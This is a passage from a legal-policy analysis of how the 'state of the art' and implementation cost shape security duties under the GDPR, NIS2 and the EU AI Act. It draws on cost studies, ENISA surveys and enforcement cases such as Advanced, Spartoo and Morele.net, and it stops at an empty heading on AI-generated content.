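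The objection is much weaker under NIS2. If a waterworks shut down because it could not afford adequate security, it would cause the disruption the directive is meant to prevent. Its owners have to find the money, and until they do, the operator has to decide which measures to introduce first. Ranking them by cost and expected benefit would be sensible, although the annex does not apply to waterworks.

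## What security measures cost, compared with the risk

The costs and risks given for the psychiatric clinic were invented, but Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021) collected real figures in *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*. They priced a set of state-of-the-art measures and compared the total with the fines and compensation that organisations had to pay. The measures cost far more than the legal risk they reduce. The comparison leaves out most of the harm that Article 32 is about, so it does not show that companies spend too much on protecting data.

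### How the study priced the measures

The researchers chose three requirements as examples: keeping personal data in emails confidential, making sure that employees know and follow data protection law, and restricting physical access to personal data. For each, they listed suitable measures, drawing on legal commentaries and recommendations such as TeleTrusT's guideline.

Vendors can quote a price but cannot tell a customer how many hours its own staff will spend on a measure. Selzer and colleagues therefore interviewed the departments of one organisation, from purchasing to the works council, and looked up vendors' prices online. In July 2020 they checked their estimates with 27 organisations of three sizes in health, retail and services, and education and research. All but one of the interviewees were at least relatively sure of the costs, and 24 thought the costs would roughly apply to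 similar organisations.

The study then calculated totals for three hypothetical organisations, with 10 employees at one site, 250 at two sites and 5,000 at five. An organisation whose processing is low-risk needs only a few measures, including a VPN, encrypted connections between email servers, individual keys and lockable cabinets. At medium risk, it adds staff training, an alarm system and someone at the gate during the day to register visitors. At high risk, it also encrypts the content of emails, staffs the gate at night and installs video surveillance.

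| Risk of the processing | 10 employees | 250 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, one-time | €14,200 | €109,000 | €2.2 million |
| Low, per year | €2,000 | €25,000 | €500,000 |
| Middle, one-time | €25,200 | €139,000 | €2.46 million |
| Middle, per year | €78,400 | €211,000 | €1.31 million |
| High, one-time | €25,200 to €78,200 | €259,000 to €277,000 | €2.48 million |
| High, per year | €78,400 to €201,000 | €461,000 to €463,000 | €2.58 million |

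The high-risk figures for the two smaller organisations are ranges because interviewed organisations of those sizes tended to skip some of the measures or use cheaper ones. These totals understate the cost of full compliance because the three requirements do not include backups, software updates or intruder detection.

### Why small firms pay more per employee

For low-risk processing, the small organisation pays €200 per employee a year and the large one €100. For high-risk processing, the small one pays €7,800 to €20,100 and the large one €516. Selzer and colleagues explain this by economies of scale. A company has to train its data protection officer whether it has ten employees or thousands, and it pays less per head when it buys training for many people.

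Their detailed cost tables point to a simpler cause, the gate staff. Registering visitors at one site costs €73,800 a year by day and €122,000 by night, however many people work there. The total of €195,800 is 97% of the small organisation's highest annual total. The large organisation pays €981,000 a year for its five gates, but only €196 per employee. Without gate staff, high-risk processing would cost about €520 per employee each year in the small organisation and €320 in the large one, so the small organisation would pay less than twice as much per employee, instead of 39 times as much.

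The study's €201,000 figure is a poor estimate of what the law costs a small firm, because Article 32 does not require gate staff. A medical practice with ten employees can restrict access with a locked door and a doorbell. The technical measures are much cheaper. Encrypting email content, for example, costs the small organisation about €4,400 once and €208 a year, so the organisation could hardly reject encryption as too expensive.

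### The expected-loss calculation

To estimate the risk, Selzer and colleagues took 85 fines that cited Article 32 from a public database, as it stood in August 2020, and sorted them by the size of the organisation fined. They estimated how often such fines occur by comparing the number of fines with Eurostat's count of businesses in the EU: 22.6 million small, 1.69 million medium-sized and 47,800 large.

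They also looked for compensation that courts had awarded to individuals. They found no award for a breach of Article 32 alone, so they used 13 rulings on other parts of the GDPR. In eight of these, the claimant received nothing. Awards in the other five averaged about €1,700, and legal costs added €1,600, for a total of €3,300.

The study calculates expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its likelihood) in two ways. The first uses the actual frequency of fines. The second assumes that an organisation has a 25% chance each year of violating people's rights, which is closer to the rate reported in company surveys, and that each violation leads to an average fine and one compensation payment.

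| | Small | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fine | €5,600 | €77,000 | €9 million |
| One fine per organisation every | 5,000,000 years | 100,000 years | 1,200 years |
| Expected fine per year (fine ÷ years) | €0.001 | €0.77 | €7,500 |
| Average fine plus €3,300 | €8,900 | €80,300 | €9,003,300 |
| Expected loss per year at 25% | about €2,230 | about €20,000 | about €2.25 million |

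In the first calculation, the risk is negligible compared with the cost of the measures, and the study concludes that most organisations seem to be "over-implementing". In the second, small organisations still appear to overspend, but large ones have an expected loss close to their costs, at €2.25 million against €2.58 million a year for high-risk processing.

That balance depends on two very large fines from the UK regulator. Without them, the average fine for large organisations falls from €9 million to €1.1 million, according to a footnote in the study. The expected loss would then be 0.25 × €1,103,300, or about €276,000, which is roughly a ninth of the annual costs.

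### Why this does not show that firms overspend

Fines measure an organisation's legal exposure, and most incidents never lead to one. Nine of the 27 organisations had suffered data breaches that they would now have to report, two of them at least 100 each, yet none had been fined under the GDPR. The people whose data leaked may still have been harmed. Selzer and colleagues acknowledge that fines and compensation do not fully reflect this harm, and they stress that the GDPR does not allow organisations to give cost priority on purely economic grounds.

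The second calculation comes closer to the real frequency of incidents but still counts only one compensated person per incident, although a single theft can expose thousands of people. The €3,300 is also a poor measure of the harm, because most of the awards in the underlying rulings concerned a failure to obtain consent.

Another problem is that both calculations compare the cost of the measures with the risk that remains once organisations have them, not with how much the measures reduce that risk. Every organisation in the sample had some protection, and according to the study, one without any would probably have a much higher chance of being fined.

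Repeating the psychiatric clinic's calculation with the study's prices shows how much this changes. Suppose a medical practice with ten employees holds 2,000 patient files and takes all the high-risk measures except gate staff, for about €5,200 a year. Suppose also that these measures lower the annual chance of a theft from 10% to 5%, and that a theft would cause each patient €500 of harm. The measures then prevent an average of 0.05 × 2,000 × €500 = €50,000 of harm a year, almost ten times their running cost. The likelihoods and the €500 are again invented, but the result depends far more on them than on the average fine.

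Few of the interviewed organisations based their spending on fines. Sixteen of the 27 had never considered what a data breach would cost them. Nine said they needed the measures to win customers, and several mentioned their reputation or the protection of trade secrets. So even in purely commercial terms, a lower expected fine is only part of what a company gains from security spending.

### What organisations spend under NIS2

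The study's prices date from 2020 and concern the GDPR. The newest figures for NIS2 come from ENISA's annual survey of security spending. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) is based on telephone interviews with 1,080 organisations in all 27 member states between May and August 2025. The interviewees, mostly senior managers, roughly estimated what their organisation spent in 2024 on security hardware, software, staff, contractors and outsourcing. The median estimate was €1.5 million, and security took up 9% of IT budgets.

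These figures are not typical of all organisations under NIS2. ENISA recruited the largest organisations first, 83% of the sample were large, and participation was voluntary. The survey also covered only the directive's more critical sectors, which exclude manufacturers of goods such as watches and fairy lights. Philippou and colleagues warn that a smaller budget does not necessarily indicate weaker security, and that changes from year to year may reflect differences in the sample.

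It is also too early to see what NIS2 has added to spending. The previous edition, ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024), which surveyed 1,350 organisations, found a share of 9%, up 1.9 percentage points from 2022. The share was unchanged in the 2025 survey, but that survey asked about 2024 budgets. Belgium's NIS2 law took effect only in October 2024, and Germany's more than a year later. Still, 70% of the organisations named legal requirements, including NIS2, as one of up to three main reasons for investing.

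The survey tells us more about the obstacles to better security. Asked for their main obstacle to implementing NIS2, 27% of organisations named old systems or industrial equipment that they cannot easily update, 23% the complexity of rules in different countries, and 20% a lack of skilled staff. Small and medium-sized organisations rated lack of money and lack of skilled staff as equally serious. They were also further behind. Of these organisations, 63% had not tested or assessed their security in the past year, compared with 24% of large organisations, and 51% took more than three months to fix critical vulnerabilities in critical systems. The cost of implementation includes staff time, so a shortage of specialists can make a measure expensive even when the software is cheap.

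### What the Commission expected NIS2 to cost

When the Commission proposed NIS2 in 2020, it had no comparable data on what the first directive had cost companies, so it used averages for whole sectors. It assumed companies spend 5.69% of their turnover on IT and 9.14% of their IT budget on security, which puts security spending at about 0.52% of turnover. In sectors new to the rules, it expected security spending to grow by 22% within three to four years, to 0.63% of turnover. In sectors the first directive already covered, it expected growth of about 12%, to 0.58%.

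The 22% is the growth in worldwide security spending between 2017 and 2020. It includes money that companies would have spent without any directive, and the Commission thought the figure was probably too high.

The Commission also seems to have made a mistake when it converted these percentages into euros. It put the average increase for a medium-sized or large food manufacturer at €630,000, but that is 0.63% of a €100 million turnover, which is the company's whole security budget after the increase. The Commission assumed that such a company already spent 0.52%, or €520,000, so the increase is €110,000 a year. In 2020, 251 organisations in five countries reported to ENISA an average budget of €175,000 for their projects to implement the first directive, which is of the same order of magnitude.

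The Commission relied on a model that predicted €11.3 billion less damage from incidents over ten years. That is about €10,000 a year for each of the roughly 110,000 entities it expected the law to cover, far less than the food manufacturer's extra cost. But the model started from about 450 incidents at critical infrastructure in 2019, and the Commission complained in the same analysis that organisations reported very few of their incidents. As with the fines, the benefit looks small partly because so little of the harm is recorded.

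The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that lighter compliance obligations could save businesses up to €14.6 billion. This figure covers a whole package of reforms, which also includes ENISA's mandate, security certification and supply chains, so it does not show what NIS2 costs. The same package would cost mobile network operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, because they would have to replace equipment from high-risk suppliers.

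### How an authority could use these figures

An authority cannot use the Commission's estimates to work out what one company should spend, because they describe whole sectors. They do show what costs lawmakers considered acceptable. If the Commission expected security budgets in newly covered sectors to rise by about a fifth, a food manufacturer can hardly call a measure disproportionate just because it raises its own security budget by a similar proportion.

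ENISA's figures can help an authority decide which companies to examine. A power company that spends 2% of its IT budget on security, compared with 9% in the survey, should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as an IT provider that includes security in the price of other services. But a company that spends 9% still has no defence if it leaves critical vulnerabilities open for months.

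The prices Selzer and colleagues collected are the most useful in an individual case, because they relate to specific measures. If a small medical practice claims that encrypting its emails would cost €30,000, an authority can adjust the study's figure of €4,400 for local wages and price changes since 2020, then ask the practice to justify the difference. To weigh the cost against the risk, the authority also needs to know how many patients the practice has, what its emails reveal about them and how likely someone is to intercept them.

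## How authorities and courts have applied the factors

In the best-documented decisions, authorities compared the organisation's measures with guidance that security agencies, standards bodies or software companies had already published. They dealt with cost in a few sentences, without weighing the price of a measure against an estimate of the risk. When they found a breach, it was therefore usually because the organisation had ignored established practice, not because a better product was on sale.

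These decisions all concern data protection law, but an authority that enforces Article 21 of NIS2 could reason in the same way.

### Passwords

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, found that the online retailer Spartoo had breached Article 32 of the GDPR by allowing weak passwords for customer accounts. According to Burness Paull's *Why Password1 no longer makes the cut under GDPR*, the CNIL objected to passwords of only eight characters from a single category, such as lowercase letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lowercase letters. If a thief steals a database that protects them only with a fast function such as MD5, a computer that makes a billion guesses a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. Spartoo could not show that these passwords would withstand an attack. The CNIL also described what a suitable password policy would contain.

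Authorities also look at how organisations store passwords. *One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification*, which the EDPB commissioned from an outside expert, Kosta, covers decisions in cases where a company operating in several EU countries dealt with one lead authority. It does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position. In the law firm Skadden's summary of the digest's lessons, *Data Protection Rulings by European Regulators Offer Insights Into Their Security Expectations*, Werry, Ridgway and colleagues (2024) write that organisations should use "state-of-the-art algorithms and protocols" such as bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2, and avoid outdated ones such as MD5 and SHA1.

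Bcrypt dates from 1999, and Argon2 came more than 15 years later. If both are state of the art, the term covers several good methods, not just the most effective one. That reading is closer to Selzer's definition of state-of-the-art measures as advanced and proven than to the EDPB's "most effective" technology on the market, although the phrase "not yet established" hardly fits bcrypt.

### Multi-factor authentication

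In August 2022 an attacker broke into the health and care systems of Advanced Computer Software Group, a British company whose software the National Health Service (NHS) uses. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker logged in to a product called Staffplan through Citrix, a remote-access program, with a valid username and password. Five and a half hours later, the attacker probably used a known flaw in Microsoft software to gain administrator rights, and then disabled antivirus software, copied about 19 gigabytes of data and installed ransomware.

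The stolen data concerned 79,404 living people. For 41,196 of them, it included especially sensitive information such as medical records, and for 890 it included details of how to get into their homes. The attack and Advanced's efforts to contain it also cut 658 customers off from its products, in some cases for more than nine months. The ICO fined Advanced £3,076,320, about half of the £6.09 million it had first proposed. Advanced agreed not to appeal as part of a settlement, so no court has reviewed the ICO's reasoning.

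The Staffplan login did not require a second factor. The attacker gained access to the whole environment through it, even though two other products, which held about 95% of the personal data in the health and care division, did require a second factor.

The ICO assessed the state of the art and the cost under separate headings for each group of measures. The table shows the publications and alerts the ICO relied on. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's security agency, and Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme for basic security.

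| Measure | Source | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Citrix | 2016 | Recommended, and "likely to be mandatory" for remote access |
| Multi-factor authentication | NCSC | 2018 | All users of cloud and internet-connected services should use it |
| Multi-factor authentication | Cyber Essentials 3.0 | January 2022 | Required where available |
| Multi-factor authentication | ICO guidance on passwords | Not given | Use it wherever possible |
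| Vulnerability scanning | NCSC | Not given | Scan at least once a month |
| Managing vulnerabilities | ISO/IEC 27002 | 2017 | Obtain information about weaknesses in good time and address the risk |
| Software updates | Microsoft | 11 August 2020 | Released a fix for the flaw |
| Software updates | NCSC | 25 September 2020 | Attackers are using the flaw, so install the fix as soon as possible |
| Software updates | Cyber Essentials 3.0 | January 2022 | Install critical fixes within 14 days |

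All four sources on multi-factor authentication describe what organisations should already have been doing. The ICO called this measure a "widely utilised industry standard" and concluded that Advanced had failed to meet "accepted industry standards". In the three-level test, these phrases fit the generally accepted rules of technology, which is a lower level than the state of the art, although they appear under the heading "State of the Art". This difference did not harm Advanced, because a company that falls below the lower level also falls below the higher one. But the decision does not help determine how far above common practice the state of the art lies.

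The ICO inferred from Advanced's own account that cost was unlikely to have been the obstacle to multi-factor login. Advanced had built and tested it for the remaining products in spring 2021 but had not introduced it everywhere, because customers seemed unwilling and the company intended to replace the old products. Some users, such as part-time cleaners and contract workers, did not have a company device for the second factor. The ICO accepted that introducing the measure might have been complex but considered it achievable. Advanced could not produce evidence from before the attack that customers had been reluctant, and the ICO would not have accepted their reluctance as an excuse.

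This treats cost too narrowly. The EDPB's definition includes time and human resources, so extra devices and slower logins for thousands of care workers are also costs, even if the customers bear them. The ICO considered them as a question of feasibility but never weighed them as costs. The result would probably have been the same, since the product held health data and the company had a working solution.

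### Vulnerability scanning and software updates

The attacker gained administrator rights through a flaw known as Zerologon, which the US standards institute NIST rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft had released a fix almost two years before the attack. Advanced could have used a vulnerability scanner, which automatically searches a network for known weaknesses, to check whether any of its servers still lacked the fix.

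Advanced already owned such a scanner and regularly used it on its corporate network, but in the health and care division it had scanned only two web applications. The corporate network also had a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which did not cover the health and care systems.

The company could not say whether it had installed the Zerologon fix on the affected server. It had no accurate record of its updates, and it had overwritten the traces when it rebuilt the systems. The ICO found an infringement based on the forensic investigation, the company's "ad hoc" approach to updates and the lack of evidence that it had applied the fix. A company without records therefore risks being found in breach even if it installed the update.

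The ICO rejected cost as an excuse for two reasons that do not fit together well. It first said that organisations of all sizes can adapt these controls, so cost should not prevent anyone from using them. It then added that Advanced was a large company with a significant turnover, already used the scanner elsewhere and had introduced it in the health division after the attack. The reference to turnover suggests that an organisation's means matter, whereas the ICO's guidance requires the same security outcomes whatever an organisation's size. When setting the fine, the ICO went further and wrote that it expects higher security standards from a company like Advanced than from a much smaller one.

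The first reason was enough to decide the point, so the company's turnover probably did not change the finding. The ICO did not estimate what regular scanning would have cost. It thought Advanced had probably saved some money by leaving out the measures, but not much. The company put the cost of responding to the attack and restoring its systems at more than £21 million, almost seven times the fine.

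### Published guidance and internal policies

The EDPB's case digest suggests that other authorities commonly rely on guidance, as the ICO does. According to CISO2CISO's *Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification*, which reproduces the digest's description of its method, a search for Article 32 in the EDPB's public register returned 62 decisions. Together with cases on reporting breaches, the digest covers 90 decisions from January 2019 to June 2023. Its analysis "often" refers to national guidance that the authorities cited in their decisions, though this gives no exact share.

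It is harder to tell how often authorities argue from cost. Werry and colleagues list dozens of measures that authorities expected or recommended, and name the password guidance of the German BSI and the CNIL as reference points, but they report no arguments about cost. This is weak evidence that authorities ignore cost, because the law firm advises clients on what to do and may have left such arguments out. The decisions also differ in how much detail they give.

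Guidance is practical for an authority to use because it is public and dated, and the authority does not have to compare products itself. But like many standards, it tends to lag behind the best available technology.

An organisation's own policies can serve the same purpose. The ICO found that Advanced had not implemented its own group-wide policy in the health and care division, and cited "compliance with its own security standards" among the company's serious failings. An internal policy is good evidence of what the company considered necessary and affordable. It is less useful as a legal benchmark, because judging companies by their own policies would reward those that promise little. If two companies fail to scan their networks, the one whose policy requires monthly scans should not be worse off merely for having written it.

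Many decisions in the digest concern mistakes by employees, for which the latest technology matters less. Werry and colleagues mention a warning before someone sends an email with many visible recipients, and test systems that contain only invented data. One corrective measure required employees to get approval from a director and the data protection officer before emailing more than three of the people whose data the organisation held. This may make sense for a small organisation that has just leaked its customers' addresses, but as a general rule it would take up a lot of management time, which is also a cost of implementation.

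### Stolen card data

A security duty also depends on which data an organisation has to protect. In 2020 the ICO fined DSG Retail, a British electronics retailer, £500,000 after an attack that affected at least 14 million people, in a case that ended in the Court of Appeal (ICO, 2026). The fine was the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied before the GDPR.

RPC's *ICO v DSG* describes a dispute over the theft of payment-card data from which the attackers could not identify anyone. DSG argued that the data were therefore not personal data in the attackers' hands, so it had no duty to protect the data against such a theft. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the argument, but the Upper Tribunal accepted it.

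On 19 February 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the Upper Tribunal in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner*. According to 11KBW's *DSG v Information Commissioner*, the security duty covers all data from which the controller can directly or indirectly identify a person, even if someone who steals the data cannot. Peykova (2026), in *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner [2026] EWCA Civ 140* quotes Lord Justice Warby, who held that a controller's precautions must be proportionate but need not "guarantee a particular outcome".

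The appeal had a single ground, so the ruling does not decide what payment-card standards required of DSG or when a measure would have been too expensive. But it does mean that a retailer cannot leave card numbers out of its risk assessment just because a thief would not know whose they are. When an organisation has to count more data as at risk, it is harder to argue that a measure is too expensive for the protection it provides.

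### Morele.net: who can say what the state of the art is?

The longest dispute over the evidence for the state of the art comes from Poland. In 2018 attackers stole data on about 2.2 million customers of the online retailer Morele.net, including the loan applications of around 35,000 of them. According to IAPP's *Takeaways from the Polish DPA's decision on personal data processing*, the company learned of the theft only when customers reported text messages with links to a fake payment page. Morele.net refused to pay the ransom the attackers demanded, and the data ended up for sale online.

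On 10 September 2019 the Polish data protection authority, UODO, fined the company about PLN 2.8 million (€660,000), its highest fine at the time. UODO treated ISO standards as a reliable benchmark for the state of the art, including some that had not been published in Polish. It also referred to ENISA, NIST and the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that lists common weaknesses in web applications.

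UODO applied these sources to two measures, two-factor authentication and network monitoring. ENISA's guidelines for small and medium-sized businesses and OWASP's 2017 list strongly recommended two-factor authentication for systems that process personal data, but Morele.net introduced it only after the attack. The company monitored its systems in some ways, but for four months it failed to notice unusually heavy network traffic. UODO considered this monitoring inadequate for a company that processed so much data.

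On 3 September 2020 the Warsaw administrative court dismissed Morele.net's challenge to the fine, according to UODO's *Court dismissed an appeal against the decision of the President* (2020). But on 9 February 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned both that judgment and the fine.

According to UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024), the court questioned whether UODO was competent to assess the company's security measures, but did not reject all of the authority's findings. The court held that UODO had to show that it had the necessary knowledge. UODO should have appointed an expert or prepared an internal document analysing the measures, to which the company could have responded.

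Not every account mentions that UODO could use an internal document instead of an expert opinion. Chambers' *DPA decisions imposing administrative fines annulled* reports that the authority should have admitted expert evidence. The company's *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication* likewise stresses that the court suggested an expert opinion as a way to obtain an objective assessment. UODO chose the internal document, and its staff wrote an analysis of the company's security. On 17 January 2024, UODO imposed a new fine of PLN 3,819,960, 35% more than the first.

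The new analysis again found that Morele.net had lacked two-factor authentication and adequate monitoring. It also found that the company had not analysed the risk of letting people log in from a public network and had left some data unencrypted, which it admitted. Morele.net was not sure which data the attackers had taken. UODO reports that the company admitted its lack of suitable solutions had been a mistake.

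In *Morele.net's Statement Regarding the UODO Communication*, the company maintains that its measures were carefully chosen, matched market practice and complied with the GDPR at the time. It considers an independent expert crucial because the events were more than five years old. It also argues that UODO had no right to increase the fine, because no aggravating facts had emerged and the Supreme Administrative Court had rejected some of the original allegations.

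The company's claim about market practice, even if true, does not decide whether it met Article 32, because that article refers to the state of the art and what most retailers did in 2018 is at best evidence of the generally accepted rules. But UODO's sources also described established measures, so the two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as established. UODO relied on what recognised bodies recommended, while the company relied on what businesses did. UODO has the better argument on two-factor authentication, because a measure can be recommended, proven and easy to buy long before most shops use it.

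The company also claimed that the UODO employees who wrote the internal analysis were biased, and asked UODO to exclude them. UODO refused because, by that reasoning, none of its employees could have worked on the case. The refusal was fair, but bias remains a concern because UODO had already fined the company once and a court had annulled that decision. An outside expert's analysis would have been more convincing, although many security experts work for companies that sell the measures in question.

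On 16 September 2024 the Warsaw court ruled in favour of UODO. UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024) reports the court's findings that the authority's staff knew enough to assess security measures, that UODO had properly justified refusing to appoint an expert, and that the internal analysis met the higher court's demands. Morele.net said it would appeal. In the Warsaw court's view, an authority may decide for itself what the state of the art requires, provided it puts its technical reasoning in writing and the company can contest that reasoning.

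A second Polish case shows the limits of this requirement. In October 2022 the Warsaw court annulled a fine of more than PLN 4.9 million against the energy supplier Fortum. A contractor, Pika, had copied Fortum's customer data into a new database that outsiders could reach, exposing the data of more than 95,000 people. GRC Report's *Poland’s Supreme Administrative Court Revives GDPR Fines Against Fortum & Pika* reports that the Supreme Administrative Court later overturned the annulment and sent the case back. In what appears to be its account of the same judgment, UODO writes that the lower court must accept the authority's findings of fact as complete. The main finding was that the data had lost their confidentiality, which an authority can establish without specialist knowledge of the security market. The judgment is therefore compatible with the stricter demands in Morele.net.

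### Burden of proof and expert evidence

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the case about the Bulgarian revenue agency (C-340/21) that a breach alone does not prove inadequate security. *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system* (Porcedda, 2024) explains that under the judgment, when someone sues for damages, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The claimant does not have to show what was wrong with them, which would be very hard for a person who has never seen the controller's systems.

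A national court must examine the measures in substance. It first assesses how likely and serious a breach was and how it could affect people. It then considers whether the measures suited that risk, given the state of the art, the cost and the circumstances of the processing. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court cannot accept them merely because the controller followed a procedure.

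The judgment also limits the role of experts. A national rule that always required an expert report would make it too hard for people to exercise their rights. A report may be unnecessary, for instance, if a supervisory authority has recently reviewed the same measures. When there is a report, the court must still make its own assessment and not simply deduce the answer from the report.

The Polish judgment of ten months earlier put the burden on the authority, but the two courts dealt with different proceedings. In a damages claim, the controller has the best access to the evidence. When an authority imposes a fine, it exercises public power and should be able to justify its technical conclusions. According to UODO, the Polish court also did not require an outside expert in every case.

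The Court of Justice did not define "state of the art". Its adviser, Advocate General Pitruzzella, had referred to the state of the art "in science, technique, technology and research". Read literally, this could include research that nobody has yet turned into a product. The three-level test places such research above the state of the art. According to Porcedda, the Court did not take up these comments.

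Porcedda criticises the Court for leaving the assessment to national courts case by case. She argues that the state of the art depends on standards that large technology companies play a central role in developing, and that courts in different countries may reach different results. She would prefer the member states to coordinate the assessment at EU level, through a new mechanism that brings together authorities with cybersecurity expertise.

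Different results seem unlikely for basic measures. The Polish and British authorities used different guidance, and the British authority applied a national version of the GDPR, but both expected a company with sensitive data to have had multi-factor authentication. Courts are more likely to disagree about newer measures, for which there is less guidance, so a coordinating body would be most useful there.

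### The hindsight objection

After a breach, investigators know which weakness the attacker used, and any measure that would have closed it looks obvious. But the organisation had to choose from many possible measures in advance, on a limited budget. TeleTrusT's guideline alone describes 42. An organisation that sensibly introduced 35 of them may still suffer an attack through a gap that one of the other seven would have closed.

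Authorities sometimes invite this objection by using improvements made after a breach as evidence. UODO noted that Morele.net introduced several monitoring tools only after the leak and reasoned that having them earlier could have prevented the theft. The ICO mentioned that Advanced installed its scanner in the health division after the attack. Such improvements show that a measure was feasible and that the organisation could pay for it, but not that the risk justified it beforehand, because a company that has just lost its customers' data will often buy more protection than it previously needed.

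The usual reply to concerns about hindsight is that guidance published before the breach sets the standard. This is largely convincing in the Advanced case. Citrix had recommended multi-factor authentication six years before the attack, and the NCSC had warned about Zerologon 22 months before it. OWASP's list also predates the attack on Morele.net. Both authorities could therefore show that the measures were known without relying on what they learned from the attacks.

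But relying on older guidance does not remove hindsight completely. So many bodies recommend so many measures that, after almost any breach, an authority can find a document that recommended the missing one. It therefore matters how urgent the measure appeared at the time. The evidence against Advanced is particularly strong because, before the attack, the missing scans had been rated the joint highest security risk to its IT infrastructure and NIST had rated Zerologon 10 out of 10. A company that put off a measure everyone considered a low priority would have a much better defence.

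The dates also have to match the period of the infringement. The ICO found that Advanced had breached Article 32 from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, until 22 August 2022. Citrix's guidance covers this whole period. The Zerologon fix did not exist until August 2020, and version 3.0 of Cyber Essentials dates from January 2022, so neither can show what the company should have done in 2018. The EDPB's digest links to the current versions of national guidance. Authorities have updated most of that guidance since the decisions, so a lawyer who used the links to judge an old incident could apply a standard that did not exist at the time.

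Some fines do not depend on hindsight. *Data Security on the Ground* (Marjanov, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2023) analysed 50 of the roughly 200 Article 32 fines known in August 2021, from 19 EU countries and the UK. It clustered the cases into four groups by their technical and legal features. In three groups, data had been lost or exposed through a targeted attack, human error or a combination of mistakes. In the fourth, nothing had happened to the data, but authorities still imposed fines because of poor organisational measures and a high risk to people.

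Authorities can therefore judge security before an attacker has exposed its weaknesses. The study cannot show how often they do so, because it covers only cases that ended in a fine. It therefore leaves out organisations that an authority investigated and cleared, whose records would show most directly which measures were good enough. Marjanov and colleagues also warn that authorities may select which cases to pursue.

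The reply is weakest for measures so new that nobody has published guidance on them. To hold an organisation to such a measure, an authority would need evidence of what vendors were selling and what leading experts thought of the measure at the time. A list of recommendations could not provide this, so the authority would need the kind of technical analysis that the Polish court demanded in Morele.net. It would also have to reconstruct a market that may have changed completely by the time it investigates.

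## How EU AI law uses the two factors

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, refers to the state of the art in its rules for high-risk AI systems, AI-generated content and the most capable general-purpose models. Of these, only the rule on AI-generated content also mentions the cost of implementation. The meaning of "state of the art" also varies. For high-risk systems it is close to accepted good practice, while the code of practice for the most capable models uses it to mean the forefront of research.

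### Where the AI Act names cost

| Provision | State of the art | Cost of implementation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8, high-risk systems | "Generally acknowledged state of the art", to be taken into account | Not named | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Article 50(2), marking AI-generated content | "Generally acknowledged state of the art", to be taken into account | Named | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
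| Article 55, testing the most capable models | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | Not named | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55, reducing their risks and securing them | Not named | Not named | 2 August 2025 |

The new dates for high-risk systems come from an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the Act's general application date, according to the think tank FPF (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and migration. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes four extra months for existing generators of AI content, and that period ended this week. As of December 2026, Articles 50(2) and 55 therefore apply, but Article 8 does not yet.

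### High-risk systems

Article 8 of the AI Act, consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 8*, requires providers to take the state of the art into account when they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, and none of them mentions the cost of a measure. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The only allowance for a company's size is that smaller companies may simplify their technical documentation.

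The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this left no room to consider cost and was unworkable. They pointed to medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. After the Commission insisted that economic considerations be excluded there, the bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

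The final wording of Article 9 leaves some room to argue about cost. It covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate information, and a provider could claim that a ruinously expensive measure is not reasonable. That claim is weaker because the legislature named cost in Article 50(2) but not in Article 9. The best reading is probably close to the EDPB's limit on cost arguments under the GDPR. On that reading, a provider may choose the cheaper of two measures if both leave an acceptable risk, but cannot call a risk acceptable because removing it would be expensive. Experience with medical devices suggests that companies still consider cost when a law leaves it out, but may keep it out of the records that an authority sees.

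The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Commission did when it asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write standards for high-risk systems. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and "accepted as good practice in technology". An earlier version of the request, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), also stated that the state of the art does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage.

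This is a modest benchmark. The words "accepted" and "consolidated", like the Act's own phrase "generally acknowledged", fit the lowest level of the three-level test (the generally accepted rules of technology) better than the middle level. A measure that leading experts recommend but few companies use would be state of the art under the GDPR but might not be under Article 8.

Standards will matter more here than they do under the GDPR. According to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". A provider that follows one will be presumed to conform with the requirements that the standard covers. But in its June 2025 request, the Commission already noted significant delays and gave the two bodies writing the standards only ten weeks to finish.

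### Marking AI-generated content

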